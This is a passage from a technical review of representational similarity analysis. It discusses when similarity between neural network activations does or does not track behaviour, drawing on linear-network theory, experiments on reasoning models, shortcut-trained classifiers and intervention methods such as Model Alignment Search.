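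Lag could account for much of this relation, as it can for snapshots from one training run, and Guan did not control for it in these correlations. The partial correlation for Fakeddit, controlling for lag, would be zero if lag had a rank correlation of 0.79 with distance and −0.79 with performance. For Yelp, 0.53 and −0.53 would be enough. The p-values, all below 0.0001, don't rule this out, because the test shuffled the distances individually and without restriction.

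Guan did control for lag in another analysis, which tested whether networks perform better on windows from their own period than on windows from other periods. Before controlling for lag, the advantage was 0.109 on Fakeddit and 0.018 on Yelp, on a performance scale from 0 to 1. It shrank to 0.027 and 0.006 when Guan compared only pairs of windows with the same lag. Dividing the timeline into equal blocks without looking at the weights gave advantages of 0.104 and 0.017 before controlling for lag, almost as large as those for the periods found from the weights. Most of the advantage therefore comes from closeness in time.

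Each network started afresh, so its weights could not drift from those of the previous network as they can within a single training run. Any steady trend in the weights must therefore come from the data. Guan measured how much the mix of categories differed between periods. This difference predicted performance better than the weights did, with correlations of −0.878 for Fakeddit and −0.407 for Yelp. Most likely, changes in the data altered the weights and also made old networks less suitable for new data.

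Guan then held both lag and the mix of categories fixed. On Fakeddit, networks still did better within their own period, by 0.038. On Yelp the difference was practically zero, at −0.0003, although the test gave a p-value of 0.02 because shuffled data produced even lower values. The weights may therefore contain information about Fakeddit beyond time and the mix of categories, but there is little sign of this for Yelp. These controls apply to whether two windows belong to the same period, so they don't show how much of the −0.617 would remain. Using the windows as items and correlating only pairs with the same lag would test this more directly.

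### Reasoning models and their base models

Two models can match in one respect and not in another. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, compared reasoning models with the models from which their developers had made them, at three levels:

- *Representation*: does each unit do the same job in both models?
- *Geometry*: are the same inputs close together and far apart?
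- *Function*: does a probe trained on one model's activations also work on the other's?

Chan and colleagues compared two ways of making a reasoning model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it tries problems and gets a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. They further trained each model and its base in the same way to turn them into embedding models.

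Their main comparison used one pair of models for each method, with 1.5 billion weights per model, and recorded the activations while the models processed solutions to hard mathematics problems. For the representation level, the researchers looked at the rotation used in Procrustes distance. They scored it from 0, if it spread every unit evenly over all the others, to 1, if it matched units one to one. For the geometry level, they used the Jaccard similarity of each item's nearest neighbours, which is the number in both models' sets divided by the number in either:

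| Measure | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then embedding training | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, then embedding training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching of units | 0.108 | 0.142 | 0.161 | 0.863 |
| Overlap of 5 nearest neighbours | 0.052 | 0.069 | 0.455 | 0.451 |
| Overlap of 50 nearest neighbours | 0.132 | 0.091 | 0.577 | 0.531 |

After reinforcement learning, roughly three of an item's five nearest neighbours were the same as in the base model, compared with fewer than one after fine-tuning. CKA, which mostly reflects the larger distances, stayed high after reinforcement learning and fell after fine-tuning. Probes also transferred better after reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning keeps the overall arrangement of the activations but reorganises the local neighbourhoods.

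The result for single units is less clear. Chan and colleagues describe the units after long reinforcement learning as almost matched one to one, but the score of 0.161 is close to the 0.108 for fine-tuning. The same pair scored 0.834 when the inputs were questions from a broad knowledge test instead of mathematics problems. Six other pairs involving reinforcement learning scored between 0.44 and 0.99 with the mathematics problems and at least 0.96 with the broader test. How much the units appear to have changed therefore depends strongly on the inputs.

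The behavioural evidence comes from benchmarks for embedding models. On a multilingual benchmark where the base models scored between 46 and 60, four models trained by reinforcement learning differed from their bases by at most 0.19 points. A fine-tuned model fell 12 points below its base, though it was slightly better on two other benchmarks. The differences after reinforcement learning were small but not all due to chance. One of the models gained 0.67 points on a programming benchmark, and the gain varied by only 0.03 between training seeds. Chan and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the models trained by reinforcement learning statistically identical to their bases.

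Structure and behaviour seem to agree here, since reinforcement learning changed both only a little, while fine-tuning changed the activations a lot and in one pair also lowered performance by 12 points. But this is a comparison of a few pairs of models, not a correlation between two dissimilarity matrices, and the pair with the 12-point drop is not the fine-tuned pair in the table. The function-level probes also use a model's activations rather than its answers, so they are closer to a structural measure than a behavioural one.

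The agreement also depends on which behaviour the researchers measured. Embedding benchmarks test whether texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together, which depends on the arrangement that reinforcement learning preserved. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at solving problems, and a behavioural matrix built from the models' solutions could show a much larger change.

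## Can systems behave alike and still differ inside?

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still arrange those inputs in completely different ways inside. A low RSA score may therefore only mean that the rest of the network doesn't use the distances between activations, so it doesn't show that the network's structure is unrelated to its behaviour.

### A matrix and its inverse

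The simplest demonstration uses a linear network with two layers of weights. The first layer turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and the second turns these into an output y = W₂h. Now take any matrix Q that has an inverse, multiply the first layer by Q, and multiply the second by Q⁻¹:

y = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Q and its inverse cancel, so every output stays the same. But the hidden activations change from h to Qh, and the squared distance between two items with activations a and b becomes

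(a − b)ᵀQᵀQ(a − b)

Rotations and reflections leave these distances unchanged, but other choices of Q can change them a great deal.

Suppose the output of the toy network with four words is the sum of its two hidden activations, a rough score for how much a word resembles a vehicle. Let Q be the matrix with rows (10, −10) and (0, 0.1), whose inverse has rows (0.1, 10) and (0, 10).

| Word | Original activations | New activations | Output of both networks |
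|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| dog | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| van | (4, 3) | (10, 0.3) | 7 |
| truck | (4, 4) | (0, 0.4) | 8 |

The output weights change from 1 and 1 to 0.1 and 20, so the output for "van" is 0.1 × 10 + 20 × 0.3 = 7, as before. But inside the system, "dog" is now next to "van" and "cat" is next to "truck", while every other pair is about 10 apart. Pearson's r between the hidden distances and the output distances falls from above 0.99 to −0.49, and Spearman's ρ falls from 1 to 0.09.

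The new network still separates animals from vehicles, but mostly through small differences in its second hidden unit, which the output weight of 20 magnifies. The distances between hidden activations depend almost entirely on the first unit, which hardly affects the output.

### When must structure and behaviour agree?

The new network needs much larger weights. If each word has its own input unit, the squared weights add up to 60 in the original network and about 600 in the new one. The smallest possible total for this task is about 21. A network with this total must place the four words along a line, at distances proportional to the differences in output.

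Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, proved a general version of this result. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits what a linear network computes into separate distinctions, such as animal versus plant:

W₂W₁ = USVᵀ

V records where each item falls on each distinction, S records how strong the distinctions are, and U records which outputs go with them. If the network uses the smallest weights that can do the task, its two layers share the strength of each distinction equally:

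W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ

where R can be any rotation or reflection. Let H hold the hidden activations and Y the outputs, with one column per item. If each item has its own input unit, the tables of similarities are

HᵀH = VSVᵀ and YᵀY = VS²Vᵀ = (HᵀH)²

The internal and behavioural tables have the same singular vectors, the columns of V, but strong distinctions stand out more from weak ones in the behavioural table, because half of each distinction is in the output weights, which don't affect the hidden activations.

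For example, suppose a network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, only the animals move, only the plants have roots, and each item also has one feature of its own. The animal–plant distinction is then 3 times as strong as the canary–salmon distinction in behaviour, but only √3 (about 1.7) times as strong inside the network. The squared distance from canary to salmon is 2 in both, while the squared distance from canary to oak is 4 in behaviour and 2.7 inside. The distances are in the same order, so RSA would give a perfect score of 1. With more complicated items, squaring the strengths can change the order of some distances, so even an ideal network could score slightly below 1.

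The result requires a linear network, the smallest possible weights, and test inputs that are uncorrelated and equally strong. Saxe and colleagues showed that training from very small random weights nearly meets the second condition. They trained four networks on the same small task. The two that started from tiny weights had different individual units but nearly identical internal similarities, which also matched their behaviour. The two that started from large weights learned the same task, but their internal similarities matched neither each other nor their behaviour.

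### Which solutions have a unique geometry?

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way in which a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible training error. They divided these solutions into four overlapping classes according to what else the network minimises. "Size" here means the sum of the squared entries:

| Solution | What it also minimises | Distances between hidden activations |
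|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map, W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations and output weights | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of all the weights | Unique |

General and least-squares solutions constrain a network's hidden activations so little that the researchers could arrange them in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers. In the other two classes, the training data fix all the distances between hidden activations, so the activations can only be rotated or reflected.

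The two unique geometries can differ. With minimum representation norm, the distances reflect the network's learned outputs. With minimum weight norm, they also reflect correlations among the inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have a similarity score below 1, even if both have a unique geometry. The formulas also imply that the squared relation found by Saxe and colleagues holds for minimum representation norm even when the training inputs are correlated.

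The classification assumes a suitable measure of error, such as squared error, and a hidden layer at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. It doesn't assume anything about the data or the training method, so it can't be used to predict which solution a network will reach.

To see how this affects RSA, Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among solutions of one class without changing their function. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably when the comparison involved a least-squares solution, but stayed constant between networks with unique geometries. Such drift during training would also lower the score in the snapshot design, just as reordering the hidden units can.

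### What favours a match?

Braun and colleagues then asked why a network would end up with a geometry that reflects its task. Good performance on new data doesn't explain this, because solutions with almost any geometry can achieve it. Resistance to noisy inputs doesn't explain it either, because such noise adds an error proportional to the size of W₂W₁, which doesn't change when Q and its inverse are inserted.

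Noise in the weights, however, adds an error that grows with the size of the hidden activations and output weights. In the word example, their total is ten times larger in the new network. Networks that must tolerate imprecise weights should therefore tend towards the minimum representation norm, where structure and behaviour match.

Nonlinear networks have similar freedom, although no complete classification exists for them. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 rectified linear units to recognise handwritten digits. Starting from small weights, it developed activations that reflected the ten digits. They then adjusted the network until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted label for every training image stayed the same. This shows that such networks exist, but not that ordinary training would produce them.

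There is some evidence that ordinary training can also produce unexpected structures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compared networks that draw the same symmetrical skull, calculating the colour of each pixel from its position. One network represented the symmetry internally, but conventionally trained networks usually developed separate but entangled pathways for the two sides. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) likewise found several internal structures among networks trained on the same task.

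Using resources economically doesn't always make a network's structure match its behaviour. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied networks whose units feed back into one another, using a task that required them to reproduce a number after a delay. Networks with the smallest weights held the number in a single, slowly fading pattern of activity, which also drove the output. Networks with the least total activity passed the number through a series of patterns and amplified it just before it was needed. In the second group, the most active patterns were not the ones that influenced the output most. Distances between activations would mainly reflect the most active patterns, so RSA could miss the patterns with the most influence on the output.

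### Important features can take up little of the activity

A mismatch can also arise because a network represents some features much more strongly than others. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network that learned to report two features of its input: an easy one, which a weighted sum of the inputs could detect, and a hard one. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%.

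Because of this tenfold difference, changing only the easy feature moves an input's internal representation about √10 (3.2) times as far as changing only the hard one. Either change alters just one of the network's answers. The RSA score would therefore be lower than if the network represented both features equally strongly, even though it uses both equally well.

The same bias affects comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained only on hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and these then dominate the activations. Networks can also represent the same hard feature in several ways that no linear transformation can turn into one another.

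When a noise ceiling is based on agreement between individuals, any difference in how two people or networks compute a feature counts as noise. A model could then reach the ceiling without representing that feature.

Homomorphic encryption, an extreme case, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The encrypted numbers look random, so the distances between them reveal almost nothing about the calculation, yet the decrypted result is correct.

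### Networks with different training histories

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Ertuğrul Mutlu tested whether networks that learn the same tasks in different orders become alike once they train on the same data. The two small image networks in each of 20 pairs started from identical weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits for 10,000 weight updates, with the same images in the same order.

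Mutlu counted a pair of networks as matched in behaviour if both were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. At some point, 16 of the 20 pairs met this standard. Their internal difference, measured as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, still averaged 0.139 and was at least 0.103 in every matched pair. Reordering or rotating a layer's units doesn't change CKA, so those changes alone can't explain the difference.

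More training did not remove the internal difference. Five pairs continued training to 50,000 updates, when their accuracy differed by only 0.18 points on average. Their internal difference was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. With five pairs, the increase could be due to chance, but the difference showed no sign of falling towards zero.

The effect didn't depend on learning different digits at different times. In another experiment, both stages contained all ten digits, upright in one and turned by 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs became matched in behaviour but still differed internally, by 0.162 on average. Replacing the rectified linear units with a version that also passes on a small part of negative inputs lowered the internal difference after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115. The difference fell in all five pairs, but the statistical tests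 were not significant.

The two networks in each pair behaved less alike than their accuracies suggest. After 10,000 updates, they misclassified about 1.4% and 1.5% of the test images on average and disagreed on 2.7%, close to the maximum possible 2.9%. If Mutlu measured both on the same images, almost all of the networks' mistakes were different. The experiment therefore shows that similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar structure, but it doesn't show that these networks behaved identically.

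It also doesn't show how much of the difference came from the order of the tasks. That would require a comparison with pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but saw the images within each task in a different order.

Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the last hidden layer of each network and found that the internal difference had little effect on their accuracy. With 25 labelled examples per digit, the average accuracies for the two histories differed by 1.0 percentage point, and with 500 examples by 0.09. Networks with either history contained the information needed to recognise digits in that layer, but the two groups arranged it differently.

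### Do similar probabilities imply similar structure?

Accuracy is a coarse measure, so one might expect a closer connection if two models give nearly the same probability to every possible answer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this for a large family of models that includes most language models. Such a model gives answer y to input x with a probability proportional to

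exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer and g(y) is the list of output weights for that answer.

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for all inputs, an invertible matrix turns one model's activations into the other's. This holds if there are more possible answers than hidden units and the activations and output weights vary in every direction. But an invertible matrix can change every distance, as Q did in the word example. So identical probabilities don't guarantee a high RSA score between the models.

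If the probabilities are only nearly the same, even this link can disappear. The researchers measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities and gives little weight to unlikely answers. Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of 0.9998 for some picture. One gives "dog" 0.00019 and "truck" 0.00001, and the other swaps those two values. The KL divergence is only about 0.0005, although the first model rates "dog" 19 times as likely as "truck" and the second does the reverse.

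Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small while their activations are far from linearly related. In one series of constructed models, they made the output weights six times larger. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the activations never rose above 0.001.

They then defined a distance based on the logarithms of the probabilities, so that differences between unlikely answers count. If this distance is at most ε and the models have M hidden units in the last layer, then, under some further conditions, their internal dissimilarity is at most 2Mε. The dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two hidden units but about 0.0001 for 4,096. They measured dissimilarity after multiplying each model's activations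 by its own output weights, which removes the effect of a matrix like Q. A low value therefore doesn't mean that the distances between the original activations agree.

The researchers also trained image classifiers with only two units in the last hidden layer. Two of these classifiers had almost the same error on new images, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so despite their similar error, their probabilities differed too much for the theorem to apply. In simpler experiments, wider networks were more alike in both their outputs and their activations.

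A follow-up tested what happens when one network learns to imitate another. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, trained some student networks to match a teacher's probabilities, using the KL divergence. Others learned to match its logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. The table shows the students' accuracy and the average canonical correlation between their activations and the teacher's:

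| What the student matched | Artificial data: accuracy | Artificial data: correlation | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 99.9% | 0.580 | 48.0% | 0.515 |
| Logits | 99.9% | 0.999 | 49.3% | 0.763 |

On a third dataset, of birds, students that matched the probabilities classified the images well. But a linear probe could identify features such as crest colour reliably from the teacher's activations and only slightly better than chance from the students'.

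The Jensen–Shannon divergence, used as a behavioural distance, also gives little weight to unlikely answers, so it can miss the same differences. Logits, when available, reveal more of them, but some of these differences involve answers the model would almost never give.

### The same geometry with a different readout

Identical activations can also produce different behaviour. In the original word network, the output is the sum of the two hidden activations: 0 for "cat", 1 for "dog", 7 for "van" and 8 for "truck". If the second output weight changes from 1 to −1, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 0. "Dog" now has the same output as "van", and "cat" the same as "truck", although the hidden distances haven't changed. Pearson's r between hidden and output distances drops from above 0.99 to −0.48, even though the hidden activations still completely determine the output.

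If training changes only the layers after the one the researcher recorded, the structural distance between snapshots is zero, however much the answers change. Recording later layers as well, or including their weights in the structural description, would reveal the change.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This seems to contradict the previous conclusion because of how they define the terms. They call two representations functionally similar if the best possible readout of each would do a task equally well. The two word networks meet this definition because their activations are identical, even though their actual readouts differ. Functional similarity does not guarantee representational similarity, since two networks can keep the same information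 about a task while one of them also keeps irrelevant details, such as the background of a picture.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, tested the language model Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that used the same fixed prompt but different words as answers. The activations before the answer were identical across tasks, so any measure based on them alone, including RSA and CKA, rated all the tasks as equally similar. But training on one task helped with some of the others more than the rest. Activations alone identified the best training task 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a measure that also used the model's errors was right 66.7% of the time. Sweeney limits this result to changes in the output layer and doesn't claim that CKA is generally uninformative.

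## Does a high score show that the structure produces the behaviour?

A high RSA score is what we would expect if a network's structure produces its behaviour, but a high score can also arise in other ways. The usual argument from a score to a cause has three steps:

1. The distances between the activations match the distances between the answers.
2. The network therefore uses those activations to produce its answers.
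3. The arrangement of the activations therefore explains the behaviour.

The first step is a measurement, although drift over time can make unrelated descriptions match. The other two steps are inferences about cause and effect, and neither follows from the score alone.

The toy network with four words shows how the second step can fail. Suppose we add two hidden units that always have the same values as the original two. The output weights are 1 for the copies and 0 for the originals, so every word has the same output as before. A researcher who records only the original units will still get a score above 0.99, even though deleting those units would not change the output.

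A real network can get a high score even if its answers don't depend on the part that the researcher recorded, because the inputs affect both the activations and the answers. For example, two similar photographs tend to produce similar activations in many parts of a network and also similar answers.

The third step can fail even if the network uses the recorded units. Suppose the output is again the sum of the two original units. Moving the activations for "cat" five units towards "van" takes them from (0, 0) to (4, 3) and raises the output from 0 to 7. Moving them five units in the direction (1, −1) leaves the output at 0, because one unit rises as much as the other falls. The output depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. The score is high because these four words differ mostly in a direction that affects the output.

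### Different features can give the same distances

Researchers often make a similar argument about two systems. If a network and a brain region arrange the same images in the same way, researchers may conclude that both respond to the same image features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested this argument with simulations in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

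The first demonstration used two simple systems whose inputs were points on a plane. In one system, the similarity of two inputs depended on the straight-line distance between them. In the other, it depended on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The inputs formed two clusters. When the clusters were centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), the distance between the centres was 9.9 and the angle was 76 degrees, and the two systems' similarities were highly correlated. When the centres were moved to (1, 1) and (8, 8) and the systems were left unchanged, the distance was still 9.9 but the angle was zero, and the correlation was low.

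In the next simulation, Dujmović and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs into ten categories. They trained one network on ordinary photographs. For the others, they altered one pixel in every photograph, at a position that depended on the category. These networks relied entirely on the altered pixel. They classified photographs perfectly with it and performed near chance without it. The pixel had no effect on the network trained on ordinary photographs.

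In one version, the researchers chose the positions so that categories far apart inside the ordinary network also had pixels far apart in the image. The RSA score between this network and the ordinary one was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. It was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to those distances or when the test photographs lacked the pixel.

The researchers ran another experiment to address the objection that such a coincidence would never happen by itself. They placed the pixels by hand, following the natural hierarchy of the categories. For example, pixels for people and animals were close together, and those for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched recordings from the human inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps to recognise objects, as well as an ordinary network did.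 Networks scored lower when the pixels were placed at random.

Many features of real photographs follow the same hierarchy of similarity. Dogs look more like cats than like ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses texture could match a brain that uses shape.

However, the brain recordings came from people who had seen the images without the added pixels. The experiment shows that a network can reach the usual score by relying on a shortcut, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks do. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether such shortcuts explain any published result.

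The same problem can affect a comparison between a network's activations and its own answers. Suppose one layer arranges photographs by background, but the network bases its answers on shapes recognised by other units. If every animal in the test set stands on grass and every vehicle on a road, the layer's distances will match the answers even though the answers don't depend on the background.

### The same distances can come from different organisation

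Even when a layer represents the right features, RSA doesn't show how those features are distributed across its units. Suppose two units produce (1, 0) for animals and (0, 1) for vehicles. Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) without changing the distance between them. Removing the first unit after the rotation would erase the distinction between the categories, because the second unit produces 0.71 for both. Before the rotation, either unit alone is enough to distinguish them, so removing the first would not have this effect.

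Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed the organisation of real networks in a controlled way. They trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then another 20 with an extra training objective. This objective made units that responded most to the same digit behave more alike, so that the units formed clusters of specialists. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The researchers then measured how similar both kinds of network were to the ordinary ones:

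| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The first three measures could not distinguish the two kinds of network, but the last, the Gromov–Wasserstein method, could. It uses distances between units, whereas RSA uses distances between inputs. Two units are close if they respond similarly to the same digits, and the method compares these distances between networks. The connections also differed. In the clustered networks, units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected to each other.

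The evidence that the two kinds of network behaved differently is weaker. On heavily blurred digits, the clustered networks averaged 28.2% accuracy and the ordinary ones 31.8%, a significant difference. But when Bertram and colleagues tested each level of blur separately, they found no significant differences.

RSA was somewhat sensitive to the change. In a series of networks with increasingly strong clustering, the score against the ordinary network fell from 0.997 with weak clustering to 0.968 at the strength used above and 0.897 at five times that strength. The extra objective also changed how selective the units were and how they were connected, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these changes. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that these measures were not designed to show that two networks have the same circuits.

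A small group of units can reproduce the geometry of a much larger one. In one analysis of recordings from 1,139 mouse retina cells, two subsets of about 100 cells had RSA scores of 0.89 and 0.95 with the whole population. The first subset covered the full range of response types, and the second consisted of ten tight clusters. Subsets of cells that contributed little to the main pattern of activity scored much lower. Still, if many groups of units have nearly the same geometry, a match between one group and the behaviour is little evidence that this group produces the behaviour.

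### Some features dominate the distances

A score can also be high when the activations match only part of the behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that computed an easy and a hard feature equally well, but the easy feature accounted for about ten times as much of the variance in the activations as the hard one.

A small example shows what this does to RSA. Take four inputs that cover every combination of the two features, and suppose that the features contribute to the squared distance in a ratio of ten to one. Each row of the table stands for two of the six pairs:

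| The two inputs differ in | Distance between activations | Answers that differ | Answers that differ in a network reporting only the easy feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard feature | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Easy feature | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 3.3 | 2 | 1 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.55 between the activations and the network's own answers, but above 0.99 between the activations and the answers of a network that ignores the hard feature. Spearman's ρ is 0.87 in both cases, so it can't be used to identify which answers are the network's own.

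Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of error when they compared trained networks. A network that had learned both features looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. The match with the easy-feature networks was real, since the easy feature did affect the network's answers, but treating it as a complete explanation would miss that the network had also learned the hard feature.

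The tendency to learn easy features first explains only part of the imbalance. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it.

A different measure might not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues saw similar biases with cosine similarity, which depends less directly on variance. Giving every direction of activity equal weight would give too much weight to the many directions that contain only noise. Researchers can test each important feature separately if they already know what the features are, but in a large network they are often still trying to find them.

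### What RSA leaves out on purpose

Defenders of RSA reply that it is meant to ignore how information is distributed across units. Dujmović and colleagues attribute this argument to Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who helped develop the method, and his colleagues Jörn Diedrichsen and Xue-Xin Wei. A later stage of processing that can combine the units freely could extract the same information before and after a rotation. It therefore makes sense to treat the two arrangements as equivalent if the question is what information is available to that stage.

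Dujmović and colleagues accept this, but they object that RSA also leaves out which properties of the inputs produce the distances. A researcher who wants to know whether the visual system recognises objects by their shape or by how they reflect light needs that information. They recommend describing a high score as a similarity between geometries, rather than between representations in general.

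This disagreement is related to an older one in philosophy about what gives an internal state its meaning. Externalists hold that its meaning depends on how it relates to things in the world, so the network that relies on a pixel and the ordinary network represent different things, however well their distances match. Holists hold that its meaning depends on how it relates to the system's other states, so two systems with the same distances have the same representations by definition.

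Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued against holism. If the meaning of "cat" depends on its relations to everything else, they said, changing any other state would change that meaning too. As Kieval explains their objection, we could then compare only whole systems, never single representations. Holists also have to accept that two systems can represent one set of images in the same way and another set differently, as the networks with the added pixel did.

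Kieval's defence of RSA doesn't depend on settling this debate. He compares RSA to describing a computer chess game. Thinking in terms of knights and rooks is a far easier way to predict the next screen than calculating every pixel. This description leaves out most of the detail, yet it supports good predictions and would still apply if some pixels were slightly different. Kieval calls this kind of regularity a *causal pattern*.

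In his view, a high score is evidence that a model and a brain region share a causal pattern. Researchers can then manipulate the model, which is much easier than manipulating a brain, and use the results to learn about the brain. The score therefore justifies using the model but does not by itself explain how the brain works.

The network that relied on a pixel is a difficult case for this account, because we would have inferred from its score a shared pattern that didn't exist. But a causal pattern should survive small changes to the inputs, and this match disappeared when the pixel was removed. Kieval's argument is therefore much stronger when a match holds across several sets of inputs chosen to break the match.

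### Inputs that separate the explanations

Better inputs can rule out some alternatives. In the example with animals on grass and vehicles on roads, shape and background predict the same matrix. The researcher could instead use an animal on grass, an animal on a road, a vehicle on grass and a vehicle on a road. The two predicted matrices then correlate at −0.5, so a layer that arranges the photographs only by background can no longer match answers that depend on shape.

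Kieval describes a 2018 study by Martin and colleagues that applied this idea to everyday objects. A hairdryer, for example, looks like a gun, but its purpose is closer to a hairbrush's. The researchers built one matrix from what people said about the objects' appearance and another from what people knew about the objects, and found no significant correlation between them. Activity in the perirhinal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, matched both matrices. Since the matrices were largely unrelated, neither match could easily be a side effect of the other.

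Researchers can also design inputs on which their models disagree. Kriegeskorte explains the approach in the Zuckerman Institute's August 2026 interview, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*. People and models classify ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, so the results hardly distinguish one model from another. His collaborator Tal Golan therefore created images that one model confidently classified as a 3 and another as a 7. He did this for every pair of models and every pair of digits, then asked people what they saw.

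Models that relied only on distinguishing features, such as the sharp angle in a 7, could not explain people's answers. The results suggested that people also use a mental model of what each digit can look like. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and both may be, for instance if people see no digit at all. Kriegeskorte says that he and his colleagues "usually find that all our current models are wrong", although some are clearly less wrong than others.

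This experiment compared the models' answers with people's and did not use RSA. Dujmović and colleagues recommend using such inputs with RSA too. Researchers would then choose items for which the competing explanations predict different matrices. This method can only separate explanations that someone has thought of, so an unknown feature that still varies with shape in the new images could produce a misleading match.

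### Changing the structure to see whether the behaviour follows

An intervention tests the second step of the argument directly. In the toy network with copied units, the original units and the copies have identical RSA scores, but only the copies produce the behaviour. Replacing the original units' activations for "cat" with those for "van" would leave the output at 0. Making the same replacement in the copies would change the output to 7.

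Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended this kind of test to pairs of networks. The networks learned a counting task in which they saw between 1 and 20 items, followed by a signal, and then had to produce the same number of responses. The method has four steps:

1. Run two networks on different sequences and stop each one partway through.
2. Rotate each network's activations so that the information that affects its behaviour is in the first few dimensions.
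3. Replace those dimensions in the first network with those from the second, and undo the rotation.
4. Let the first network continue, and check whether it now behaves as the second one would have.

For example, if the first network has counted three items and the second has counted seven, the first should produce seven responses after the replacement. If h₁ and h₂ are the two networks' activations, the new activations are

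h = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D)Q₁h₁ + DQ₂h₂]

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the rotations, with an overall scaling, and I is the identity matrix. D has ones on its diagonal for the dimensions to be replaced and zeros everywhere else. Grant trained the rotations to make the replacements work, without changing the networks themselves, and then tested them on new sequences. The score is the share of trials in which the network gives the expected responses. Grant made replacements in both directions and reported the worse result.

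Grant compared a recurrent network with a transformer, both of which solved the same task almost perfectly. RSA and CKA gave their hidden activations high similarity scores, but replacing one network's activations with the other's mostly failed to transfer the behaviour. Earlier research on this task explains why. The recurrent network keeps a running count in its hidden activations and updates it with every item. The transformer can look back at the whole sequence and recomputes the count at each step, so changing its activations at one step has little effect on what it does later. The high scores did not reveal this difference in how the networks use their activations.

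The low result applies only to the activations that Grant replaced. The information the transformer needs for counting must be somewhere in the model, and replacing its activations at every earlier position might have transferred the behaviour.

RSA also gave a low score in a case where the intervention transferred the behaviour well. It compared the input embeddings of two recurrent networks using Spearman's correlation, and switching to Pearson's correlation raised the score almost to its maximum. A low score can therefore come from the choice of coefficient, even when one network can use the other's activations.

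A successful transfer can be misleading too. In an older method called *model stitching*, the researcher trains a mapping from one network's activations to another's and lets the second network finish the task. Stitching worked almost perfectly on the counting task even when the mapping had only two dimensions, while Grant's method needed about four. However, stitching can use information that the first network contains but never uses. Grant's method discourages this by also requiring that replacements work between different sequences in the same network, though it can't guarantee that it excludes all unused information.

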